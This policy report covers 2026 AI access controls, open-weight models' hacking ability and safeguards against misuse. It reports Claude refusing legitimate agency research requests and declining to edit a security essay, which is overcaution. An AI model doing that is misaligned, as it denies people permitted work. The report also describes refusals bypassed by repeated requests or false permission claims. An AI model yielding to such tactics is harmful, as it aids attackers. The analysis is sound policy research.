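The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June, and lifted the controls four days later. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's count, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, to notify it quickly of significant jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* presents these commitments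 as the condition for lifting the controls.

The order required an access control that Anthropic did not have, since it seldom checks identity. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need nationality controls. When the models became available again, it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

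The order made Fable 5 unavailable for 18 days to both phishers and legitimate users such as hospitals, and some customers turned to open-weight models. It was stricter and less targeted than any measure against misuse that Anthropic had chosen for itself.

OpenAI faced a milder intervention. The government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). In late June, OpenAI released the model only to a small set of approved customers. By August, GPT-5.6 Sol was its general-purpose model.

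Both restrictions have ended, but the way they ended would not prevent another. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the settlement a "fragile truce". Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a transparent process based on technical facts.

### The dispute over military use

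In June the government wanted Anthropic to serve fewer people, but earlier in the year it had wanted the company to loosen its restrictions on the US military. The Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, three days after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave it six months to hand its work to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

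Anthropic thus kept its restrictions even though the customer had unusual power to punish it. This is stronger evidence than any framework score that a provider will sometimes keep a limit on use when doing so is expensive. But the Pentagon was open about what it wanted. When a misuser hides his purpose, as Microsoft's Israeli customer apparently did, the provider never has to choose between enforcing its rules and keeping the customer's business.

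The courts have since disagreed about the government's response. Hegseth had designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation separately. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation in March and ruled it unlawful in August. She found that the government had retaliated against a critic, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), and noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after supposedly concluding that it might sabotage its own software. A week later, a Pentagon official said the company was still designated a risk.

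On 25 September a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the Pentagon's other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, defines a supply-chain risk more broadly. The majority held that the definition covers a supplier with no hostile intent, while the dissenting judge thought it required malice. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) sets out the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused requests during an operation.

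That fear is reasonable for a military that depends on the model, but providers also rely on refusals and terms of use to prevent misuse. After this ruling, a supplier's safeguards can count against it even if it acted in good faith. In October, seventeen former national security officials asked the court to reconsider. They warned that no company could keep its safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" led to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The ruling covers only defence procurement, so Anthropic can still refuse to help a phisher, but it gives companies that want military contracts a reason to place fewer restrictions on the Pentagon.

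On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. For now, Lin's injunction blocks one designation and the other remains in force. Defence contractors may therefore have to stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon if the Pentagon directs them to, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

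### What the law adds

Legislation can penalize companies for breaking their commitments. According to GovAI, lawmakers used the companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues caution that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A vague framework is also harder to violate, so the fine may discourage companies from making specific promises as well as from breaking them.

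California's law covers only catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A phishing campaign against one bank falls far short of that. Anthropic probably would not have had to report even the unauthorised use of Mythos to the state, because the duty to report unauthorised access concerns a model's parameters and applies only if someone dies or is injured.

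The EU can impose much larger penalties. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million.

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and they can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. The Code addresses access and monitoring more directly than SB 53 does. Its examples of suitable safeguards include monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs, and initially limiting access to vetted users. These are only examples, so a provider can choose other measures if it can justify them.

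The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like SB 53, is built around the developer's own safety policy. Illinois has a law on audits, which could help with the first test of credibility. An auditor with access to a provider's logs could check whether its staff review flagged accounts, which customers cannot see. But a company could pass a review limited to procedures, like the one Anthropic promised, even if its classifiers miss most phishing.

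The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also provides for an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. The Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, but its auditors could expose breaches if they published their findings. Otherwise, it may repeat the main weakness of the 2023 commitments.

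Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act specifies whose identity a provider must check, how long it must keep its logs, or when it must report a suspicious user to the police. Laws about particular harms can be more specific. US law, for example, requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. For most other misuse, an access control becomes a legal duty mainly when the developer writes it into a framework that the law covers.

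Anthropic sets out its legal and voluntary commitments in different documents. Its Responsible Scaling Policy refers readers to separate compliance frameworks for laws such as SB 53, and Anthropic published one of these frameworks in December 2025. Stelling and colleagues graded the voluntary policy then in force rather than the framework because they found the policy more comprehensive. Some of Anthropic's most detailed commitments may therefore be in the voluntary policy, which regulators are less able to enforce.

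## Open-weight releases

When a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), it gives up most of the controls described so far, including identity checks, monitoring and account bans. It can publish a safer version later, but it cannot change the copies people have already downloaded.

De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, lists other measures that stop working once a model's weights are released, including request limits and watermarks, which are hidden signs that identify a model's output. He also warns that investigators will struggle to trace an attack to a model that ran on a private computer. Even then, a bank can still detect phishing emails, and the police can trace payments.

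An open-weight model keeps its trained refusals when it is released, but users can train them away with far less computing power than the original training took. Some refusals are weak even before this retraining. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) but had no power to change the findings. According to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the model's protections had improved since the previous version but proved fragile when testers tried to get round them, particularly on hacking.

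Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company instead of downloading them. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) names seven services that offer Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October. These hosts can check identities, keep logs and close accounts. A phisher turned away by one host can try another or download the weights, so these controls work best against people who won't do either.

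### How far open models lag in hacking

A misuser who switches from a hosted closed model to an open-weight one loses more capability the further open models lag behind. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this lag for hacking in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier.

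One set of tests had 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography, finding vulnerabilities and breaking into websites. AISI rated 18 as suitable for technically minded people with little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and eight for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models from four months before. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

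AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The full attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which came out just under seven months before it. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

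AISI concludes that the two open models perform like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the best models at hacking at the time.

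The open models were also much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Short tasks that both models always solved cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 44 attempts with the open model for the price of one with the closed model. Where a target tolerates repeated attempts, the extra tries can make up for a cheaper model's lower reliability.

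Safeguards hardly interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeated requests were enough to get past this.

AISI did not tune its setup for the open models, so its results probably underestimate their abilities slightly. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so its results overestimate what any model could do against a well-defended company. AISI gives the network results less weight, partly because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The tests measured only hacking, not how far open models lag in biology or fraud.

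### Kimi K3

AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for publishing the weights. Besides the simulated network, AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test based on 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. A model gets credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering the flaw to running its own code on the target.

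| Result | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Vulnerabilities through which the model ran its own code | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average steps completed in the simulated network, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 was well behind the best US models, but it did finish the whole network attack once in ten attempts. The strongest US models finished it six and seven times. The institutes ran only a few tests on Kimi K3 and call the results preliminary.

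Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from developing exploits or attacking the network. The institutes published their findings before the weights were due, so Moonshot apparently could still have blocked such requests but chose to allow them. It could not reverse that choice after publishing the weights.

The table probably overstates how much a misuser loses by switching to Kimi K3. The institutes turned off the US models' outer safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but the public versions have these safeguards on. A hacker whom Claude refuses might get more help from Kimi K3, even though it is weaker.

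The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse on hacking than on general tests. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of training it on answers from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so there would be few good answers about hacking to copy. If this is right, access controls on closed models also slow open models' progress in hacking. But the accusation is unproven, and Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking. Models can also learn to hack without distillation. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 by having it practise hacking in controlled environments.

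### Other measurements of the lag

Tests of general ability give similar results. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that open models have trailed by an average of eight points on this index, which Epoch equates to about four months. The gap was five points on 1 September. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, also estimated the lag from the length of tasks that models can complete, and got 4.4 months.

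CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 similar in hacking to Opus 4.6 but similar overall to GPT-5.2, an older model.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
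| AISI, simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None (worse than Sonnet 4.5) | Over 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI's index | Leading open models | Leading closed models | About 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | Leading open models | Leading closed models | 4.4 months |

Mozilla's figures also imply that the lag is shrinking. Mozilla estimates that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. They may not continue, because catching up with a leader whose methods and answers can be studied is easier than overtaking it.

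Results that developers publish themselves warrant more caution. DeepSeek V4 looked roughly level with the best US models on the benchmarks its developer chose. CAISI, which had committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, found that the model lagged behind on several other benchmarks, including a hacking test.

### Did an open model catch up with Mythos Preview?

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners on 7 April 2026. If open models lag by AISI's estimate of four to seven months, one of similar ability would appear between 7 August and 7 November 2026. The 2025 lag of six to ten months would put it between October 2026 and February 2027. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump.

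An early headline in *Alert*, from the trade publication SecureWorld, claimed that GLM-5.2 had "matched Mythos" at finding bugs. Finding flaws is only part of an attack, however, and Mythos was far ahead at exploiting them. According to a social media post reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, more than twice GLM-5.2's score and well above Kimi K3's.

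GLM-5.3 came closer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported its announcement on 14 August, a week into the predicted period. By Z.ai's own figures, the model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It came third behind those two on ExploitBench, among the models Z.ai tested. Z.ai considered the model dangerous enough to hold back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used it in controlled environments. It then published them under a licence that permits almost any use, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports.

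Three independent tests from November show open models level with some of the best closed ones, or close behind:

- Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, had models break into two simulated corporate networks. A version of GPT-6 Sol available only through OpenAI's Daybreak programme met about 81 percent of the objectives and a DeepSeek model 73 percent, according to Mediafax. In the harder network, they met 27 and 21 of 31 objectives. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol.
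- The security firm A Security planted 14 vulnerabilities in each of several web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of them in every run and GLM-5.3 found 86 percent, matching or beating five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI (Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*).
- In BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21 of 100 web security problems, one fewer than the leader, Claude Opus 5.

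A Security and BB Arena did not test Mythos Preview, and the published account of Vals' two networks includes no score for it. Safeguards may also have lowered some of the closed models' scores. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 ranks below several open models on Vals AI's wider leaderboard, although it shares its underlying abilities with a restricted model.

By 7 November, open models had therefore probably caught up with Mythos Preview at finding some kinds of flaw. No public test seems to have shown that any of them could match it at turning flaws in well-protected software into working attacks.

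### What the delay is worth

Defenders can use the lag to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get an equally good model. A paper summarised in the same post compared 13 large US companies that had Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic bars from using it. The 13 disclosed about 120 percent more flaws, or roughly 36 extra per company each month, which would total 1,900 to 3,300 extra flaws over four to seven months. A comparison with 26 large companies outside China showed a smaller gain of about 40 percent, which would mean 600 to 1,100 extra flaws over the same period.

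These totals assume a constant rate, and Anthropic chose the companies, which may have been improving their security anyway. The benefit also depends on how quickly people install the fixes. *a year to fix security*, a software developer's post on jyn.dev, argues that this is the hard part, because critical systems often need an in-person visit or a carefully staged update to avoid an interruption. A power company that runs a decade-old operating system gains nothing from a fix to a newer one. Once a fix is public, attackers can also study it to learn what was wrong.

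The delay helps much less against the phisher. He exploits employees' trust, and older open models already write good office emails. A bank could use the extra months to introduce hardware security keys, but it doesn't need access to Mythos Preview to do that.

### The argument that controls are pointless

Some commentators conclude that restricting closed models is no longer worthwhile. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on better security. The argument can be set out as four claims:

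- Open models can do most of what misusers want.
- Misusers can obtain and run them.
- Misusers whom a hosted model refuses will therefore switch, and the refusal prevents little harm.
- Access controls meanwhile hinder defenders.

Open models are good enough for some crimes but not others. Uren says that ordinary hacking no longer requires the best models, and the tests above support him. He accepts that open models cannot yet run a whole campaign by themselves. In July, neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 could produce a complete exploit for any of the 41 Chrome flaws, while the leading US models did so for about half. For attacks that difficult, restricting access to the best models still denied attackers a capability that open models lacked.

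Anyone can obtain an open model, but the most capable ones need expensive hardware. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, and Meta suggests running it on two linked Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. A criminal gang could afford these more easily than a teenager could. Renting a server costs less upfront, but the rental company has a payment record and can close the account. Smaller models run on cheaper machines, though forum users complained that offline models were slow and weak. Removing a model's refusals also doesn't give it new skills, and *a year to fix security* suggests that such models may do worse on malicious tasks, though it predicts that this will improve.

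Uren's main example weakens the claim that misusers will switch to open models. The research group OALABS found that a young man in Ethiopia had used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies. He carelessly edited his CV on a server he was using for the attacks. Uren believes the man could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open model, on his own machine. Yet he had chosen hosted models from two US companies, even though they could record his requests. The Center for AI Safety's *AI is assisting cyberattacks* notes that hacker groups favour DeepSeek because it refuses less, but that some have also succeeded with Claude Code and ChatGPT.

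Hosted models are convenient and usually better, so some misusers will keep using them, where providers can monitor them. But the hacker in Ethiopia had little reason to switch to an open model. Across more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. When a model objected, he toned down the request and repeated that he had permission to test the systems. His case shows that misusers prefer hosted models when the controls are easy to get past, but it doesn't show whether stricter controls would drive them to open models.

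Access controls may still reduce harm when a misuser switches to a weaker open-weight model, because he is less likely to succeed with it. The controls become less valuable as open models improve, but they become worthless only when an equally good open model is just as easy to use. Even then, people who act on impulse may give up rather than switch.

Access controls also hinder defenders. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) argues that blocking security research gives attackers an advantage, and reports that Claude Fable 5, when asked to edit the essay, handed it to a weaker model because of its topic. Such refusals forced Hugging Face's staff to fall back on GLM-5.2. Trusted-access programmes are meant to solve this problem, but only for defenders who have joined before they need help. The problem is a reason to admit more defenders and make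 refusals more precise. It would justify dropping the controls only if defenders gained more from that than attackers did.

Uren's argument is therefore strongest for well-organised criminals doing ordinary work, who can run a good enough model themselves. It is weakest for attacks that only the best models can carry out and for people who won't bother to look for an alternative.

### Marginal risk

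The same reasoning can be applied to a developer deciding whether to publish a model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that the developer should consider the marginal risk, meaning the harm the release adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. They propose six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
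2. Estimate the risk that exists without the open model.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the open model adds to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could deal with the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, they found too little evidence to establish the marginal risk for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

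An open-weight release can add very different amounts of risk for different threats. Criminals already have open models that write phishing emails, and banks already have spam filters and login checks, so a model that writes slightly better emails adds little risk. If the same model were also the first open one to produce complete browser exploits, it would add a lot of risk.

Assessing marginal risk can understate the total risk when developers release many models in succession. Suppose a novice has a 5 percent chance of carrying out some attack, and each of five releases raises it by three percentage points. A developer who compares its model only with the previous one would find a small marginal risk, but together the releases would raise the chance to 20 percent. Regulators could capture the total increase by comparing every model with the same fixed starting point, but this would also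 hold the fifth developer responsible for the risk added by the first four.

### The case for openness

Publishing weights has benefits that a hosted service cannot fully provide. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on a phone without a signal. AISI notes that users of open weights can keep their data private and that a provider cannot change or withdraw a model they depend on. Outside researchers also need the weights for some kinds of safety research.

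Open models also help defenders. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) pointed out that if the US had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had only the US models that refused to help it. By Z.ai's own count, its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and the company offers to scan open-source software for bugs. But attackers can use the same models to search for unpatched flaws.

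Another argument for open weights is that they limit the concentration of power. If only a few companies have capable models, they decide who may use them and for what, and a government can put pressure on all of them at once. The US directive that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed how quickly customers could lose a model they relied on. Nobody can take back an open model in this way, which protects users against arbitrary decisions but also hinders justified ones.

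Openness doesn't completely remove AI providers' power, because users still depend on someone to train the next model. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included enough information about the training data to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told AFP that China may not want models as strong as Mythos to be open either.

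### Firms after the June restrictions

Some businesses responded to the directive by looking for models that nobody could switch off. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Crackdown on Top AI Fuels Open-Source Surge*, an AFP report, quotes the co-founder of a music start-up who realised how dependent he was when Fable 5 disappeared and began to see open models as an alternative. The head of another company said depending on one model makes a product much less reliable, and that customers no longer buy from only one developer.

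The usage figures in the same report are less clear. The combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on the reseller OpenRouter fell from 55 percent in January to 33 percent in June. The directive came on 12 June, so it cannot have caused most of the six-month decline. Price probably mattered more. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as comparable closed models.

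Open models remained popular on OpenRouter after the restrictions ended. A new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model there in the week after its release on 17 October, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. But OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch between models, so its figures may not reflect which models hospitals or banks use. The evidence shows that the restrictions increased interest in open models, but it doesn't show how many firms switched to them as a result.

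A firm that runs an open model on its own servers takes over the provider's role of monitoring for misuse. If an employee uses the model for fraud, no outside company will notice the pattern of use, so the firm has to keep and review the logs itself.

### Sexual abuse imagery

For years, open-weight models have been good enough for offenders to make sexual abuse imagery without going through an AI provider. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed, reported on a dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be illegal and judged that 2,978 broke UK law. The IWF found that offenders relied mainly on open image models such as Stable Diffusion. They could legally download all the software they needed and make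 as many images as they wanted offline, where nobody could detect them.

The lag between open and closed models makes little difference to AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery. An offender needs only a model that produces realistic pictures, and one that does so runs on an ordinary gaming computer. An abusive image does harm as soon as it is made and shared, whereas a hacker who gets an exploit from a model must still find a way into a defended network. Defenders also have nothing they can repair during the delay. The IWF found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024, although these totals don't show how many came from open models.

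A hosted provider's refusals can therefore do little to stop committed offenders. They still restrain other users, as Grok showed when it didn't refuse and people used this mainstream service to make large numbers of sexualised images. To deal with people who already have the software, the authorities have to rely on criminal investigations and on getting websites to remove specialised models and images.

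### Safeguards that survive publication

Developers could try to build protection into the model's parameters. One approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it and has no hidden ability that someone could restore. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text about biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept their other abilities and resisted efforts to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, far more than earlier protections had withstood.

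Filtering makes misuse harder but doesn't rule it out. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone included it in the request, so a person who already has the right documents gets some help. The experiment used small models, and a larger one might work out some of the missing facts from what it knows. Someone with enough data and computing power can also keep training a filtered model to teach it what was left out.

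The other approach, tamper resistance, is to train a model so that later attempts to change its behaviour fail or damage the model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported promising results. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) then tested that method and another, and found that small changes in how an attacker retrained the model could defeat them. A closed provider can add a new classifier after such a discovery, but an open-weight developer has to get the protection right before release.

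De Gregorio suggests publishing most of a model while keeping its most dangerous abilities behind a licence or identity check, but accepts that this is technically difficult. Z.ai did something much simpler with GLM-5.3, delaying it by two weeks to give vetted defenders a head start. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over the model afterwards. Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people can modify it. AISI thinks no current approach is sufficient, but that several together could meaningfully reduce the risk.

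These methods work much better against some threats than others. A developer can leave out most texts on dangerous viruses and still have a model that is useful to ordinary customers, and the missing knowledge is specialised and hard to replace. Hacking is harder to prevent this way, because a model that understands how programs fail is also better at writing and repairing them. Filtering does almost nothing to prevent phishing, because a model that can write ordinary workplace emails can also write phishing emails.
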